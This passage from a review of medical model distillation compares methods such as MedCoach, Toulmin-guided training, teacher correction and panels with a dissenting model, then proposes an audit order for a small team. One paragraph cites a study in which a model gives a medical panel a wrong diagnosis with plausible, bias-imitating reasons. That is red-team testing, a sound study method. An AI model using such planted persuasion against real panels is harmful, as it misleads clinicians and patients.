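MedCoach tries to make the teacher's reasoning easier to learn and more accurate. One of its training questions is which drug for an irregular heartbeat is paired with the correct treatment for an overdose of that drug. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, writes a long reasoning trace. A second model, the coach, breaks the trace into sub-questions, such as whether norepinephrine is the right treatment for a sotalol overdose, and finds the passage that answers each one.

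Software then searches a medical knowledge graph, a collection of linked facts like the one in the RareDxR1 project. It finds that sotalol can slow the heartbeat. The coach rewrites the passage to agree with the relevant facts, then writes a deliberately wrong version, such as one that denies this side effect. The student trains on the sub-questions first, then learns to prefer the correct passages to the wrong ones, and finally trains on the complete rewritten traces.

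Li and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student.

| Training | Average of five tests | MedQA | MMLU-Pro, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary distillation | 62.5 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| Sub-questions | 63.8 | 67.6 | 71.8 |
| Sub-questions and knowledge graph | 64.3 | 71.8 | 64.6 |
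| Full method, with wrong versions | 65.0 | 73.7 | 65.2 |

The full method beat ordinary distillation by 2.5 points on average and by 8.5 on MedQA. But the knowledge graph lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 7 points, perhaps because it covers the wrong facts for that exam. The graph focuses on precision medicine, so it may also help less in other specialties.

Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the student's reasoning contained fewer false statements. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy can rise while reasoning gets worse, so a MedCoach student still needs a step-by-step audit. Li's team also discarded the answer key, so the method can't filter out teacher responses with wrong answers. This matters most where the teacher is weak. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 93% on MedQA but only 68% on PubMedQA, and the training questions came from both.

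Like RareDxR1's fact check, the method would probably miss the epilepsy shortcut. The coach takes its sub-questions from the teacher's trace, so if the trace never mentions the heart, none of the sub-questions will either.

### Toulmin-guided training

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of a well-supported argument. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, trained students to include all of them in a diagnosis. For the collapse case, the parts could look like this:

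| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | The patient collapsed, has epilepsy and has complete heart block |
| Rebuttal | A seizure could explain the collapse but not easily the heart block |
| Warrant | Heart block can reduce blood flow to the brain |
| Backing | Complete heart block is a recognised cause of collapse |
| Qualifier | Very likely, though a witness's account would help |
| Claim | Heart block caused the collapse |

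The training has three stages, modelled on a doctor's career. The student learns to list the findings and possible diagnoses, then to justify its main diagnosis and reject the others, and finally to state a conclusion and how certain it is. If the conclusion differs from its first choice, the student must explain what evidence changed the diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 writes several versions of each part, model judges score them, and DeepSeek-R1 combines the best ones into a training example.

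Zhan and colleagues tested the students on 897 published case reports. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Both scores are judges' ratings from 0 to 100, so the diagnosis score isn't the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Method | Diagnosis | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step, no training | 25.7 | 62.4 |
| Training on ordinary reasoning traces | 32.1 | 60.8 |
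| Training on Toulmin arguments, all at once | 30.1 | 70.8 |
| Training on Toulmin arguments in three stages | 32.6 | 72.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 73.1 |

Compared with prompting alone, ordinary traces improved the diagnosis score but lowered the reasoning score by 1.4 to 1.7 points in all four models tested. The drop is small, but it is in the same direction as the decline Jiang and colleagues found.

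The same scoring system chose the training examples and graded the student models, which favours the Toulmin method. Scores from clinicians who didn't know the source of each argument are a fairer check. On 50 cases, the clinicians gave the method's reasoning a score of 71.0, compared with 54.5 after training on ordinary traces and 61.0 after reinforcement learning.

The requirement to explain a change of diagnosis could help reduce anchoring, but Zhan and colleagues didn't test this with misleading suggestions or with findings that arrive in stages. A biased argument can also follow a fixed structure. The model that suggests a panic attack in a woman with chest pain could supply data, a warrant and a rebuttal for that diagnosis and still give her divorce too much weight.

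### When a correction teaches the teacher's bias

Some methods have the teacher correct the student's mistakes. In MedThink, Su and colleagues have the teacher review the student's answers after a first round of training and explain how to reach the right ones. However, they count an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the teacher's. If a student correctly suspected a heart attack in a woman but the teacher diagnosed a panic attack, the teacher would "correct" the student. Their main teacher scored only 67 out of 100 on one of the medical exams, so wrong corrections could be common. Using the answer key to identify mistakes would avoid this problem.

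MedThink's accuracy results are also mixed. On 200 new questions about digestive diseases, its student answered 116 correctly, while a simpler variant answered 122. Its leading overall score of 56.4% includes results on 755 questions from the training set.

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, trained students to repair faulty reasoning and also gave some traces more influence than others. If $L_r$ is the student's loss on the reasoning and $L_a$ its loss on the answer, a trace's weight is proportional to

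$$
\exp\left(-\frac{L_r+L_a+|L_r-L_a|}{\tau}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{2\max(L_r,L_a)}{\tau}\right)
$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. The two sides are equal because adding the difference between two numbers to their sum gives twice the larger one. With $\tau = 1$, a trace whose larger loss is 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one whose larger loss is 1.5.

On general reasoning tests, the combined method raised the average accuracy of a Llama 2 student from 44.3% with ordinary distillation to 52.9%. The repair exercises alone raised it to 51.8%. The weighting could be a problem for a biased student because it gives little weight to traces with a high loss. A faulty trace can have a high loss, but so can a sound one that differs from what the student usually predicts. If a student rarely suggests heart attack as a diagnosis for women, the method would give little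 weight to the traces most likely to change that. Xie and colleagues tested accuracy and whether the reasoning supported the answers, but not cognitive or demographic bias.

### Prompts and panels after training

A debiasing prompt is the easiest remedy because it requires no retraining. In the Blicket test, it worked better than training. But in the consultations with a stubborn patient, debiasing prompts sometimes lowered accuracy. For demographic bias, Poulain and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting generally reduced the differences between groups, and that combining it with their training worked best. A prompt can also slow responses by making them longer. Think-in-Opposites increased Qwen3-32B's output in the number task from about 1,030 to 1,450 tokens per turn.

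Another approach is to have several models discuss a case. Such panels often agree too quickly, so *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a model assigned to disagree. A moderator model judges how hard the case is and chooses the experts. The dissenter looks for weak arguments and missed diagnoses, and objects more forcefully when the others agree quickly. If two objections in a row change nothing, the discussion ends and the moderator decides.

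On hard MedQA questions, the panel with a dissenter settled on an answer without real discussion 17% of the time, compared with 61% and 64% for two earlier panel systems. Across nine sets of hard medical questions, the same panel averaged about 45% accuracy, while o3-mini, the model it was built on, averaged 28% alone.

Preventing quick agreement may not have caused this improvement. In one of the earlier systems, 64.0% of all MedQA answers and 61.9% of the wrong ones came without real discussion, so quick agreement didn't make an error more likely. In the other system it did, since 61.0% of all answers but 68.1% of the wrong ones came without real discussion. The longer discussions also use more computation, which could improve accuracy by itself.

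Wang and colleagues did not test whether the dissenter would catch a deliberately planted bias. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, used more relevant material, 16 case reports involving cognitive bias. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) uses a more controlled design, in which one model gives a medical panel a wrong diagnosis with plausible reasons, worded to imitate one of nine biases. A developer could run that test with and without a dissenter.

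A panel also requires several model calls for each case, which may be too slow for a clinic with one small server. If all the models in the panel were trained on the same teacher's outputs, the dissenting model may have the same bias it is meant to counter.

### An order of work for a small team

Before changing anything, the team should reserve half of its matched test cases for the final check. It should also retrain the current student with a different seed, because a bias that disappears on retraining may not need a remedy. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each audit finding. Most of these choices are judgements based on indirect evidence and have not been proven in clinical settings.

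| Audit finding | Try first | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The student cites a diagnosis that nobody made | Delete leaked labels from the traces | Search for such claims in new answers, and check accuracy |
| Reasoning gets worse while accuracy rises | Retrain without the answer-shown traces, then try a larger student or MedCoach | Step-by-step audit with clinicians |
| Advice changes with race or sex | Balance the training cases, then try counterfactual-fairness training | Paired cases, including some where the difference is justified |
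| The student keeps its first diagnosis | Prompt it to seek contrary evidence, then train on traces written with that prompt | Cases in stages, with decisive findings and unsupported objections |
| The student accepts a patient's wrong theory | Have a separate reasoning model hold the conversation | Consultations like those of Zuo and colleagues, with right and wrong theories |
| Bias appears with one teacher but not another | Use the less biased teacher | Both teachers again, with several students each |
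| The original student was already biased | Choose another student model | The same cases before and after distillation |
| Bias appears with no visible cause in the traces, and teacher and student share a base model | Choose a student from another model family | The same bias test, with several training seeds |

Deleting phrases and adding a prompt take only hours, so it makes sense to start with them even when retraining looks more promising. Generating new traces takes more work, and fairness training also requires someone to check which questions should have the same answer for everyone. The team should change one thing at a time, or it won't know which change worked.

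After each change, the team should repeat the accuracy test, the step audit, and the test for the bias it was trying to fix. For demographic bias, it also needs the results for each group. In the earlier heart attack example, the model ordered an immediate tracing for 92% of men and 85% of women. A remedy that lowered the men's rate to 85% would bring the bias score from −0.07 to zero but leave the women's rate unchanged.
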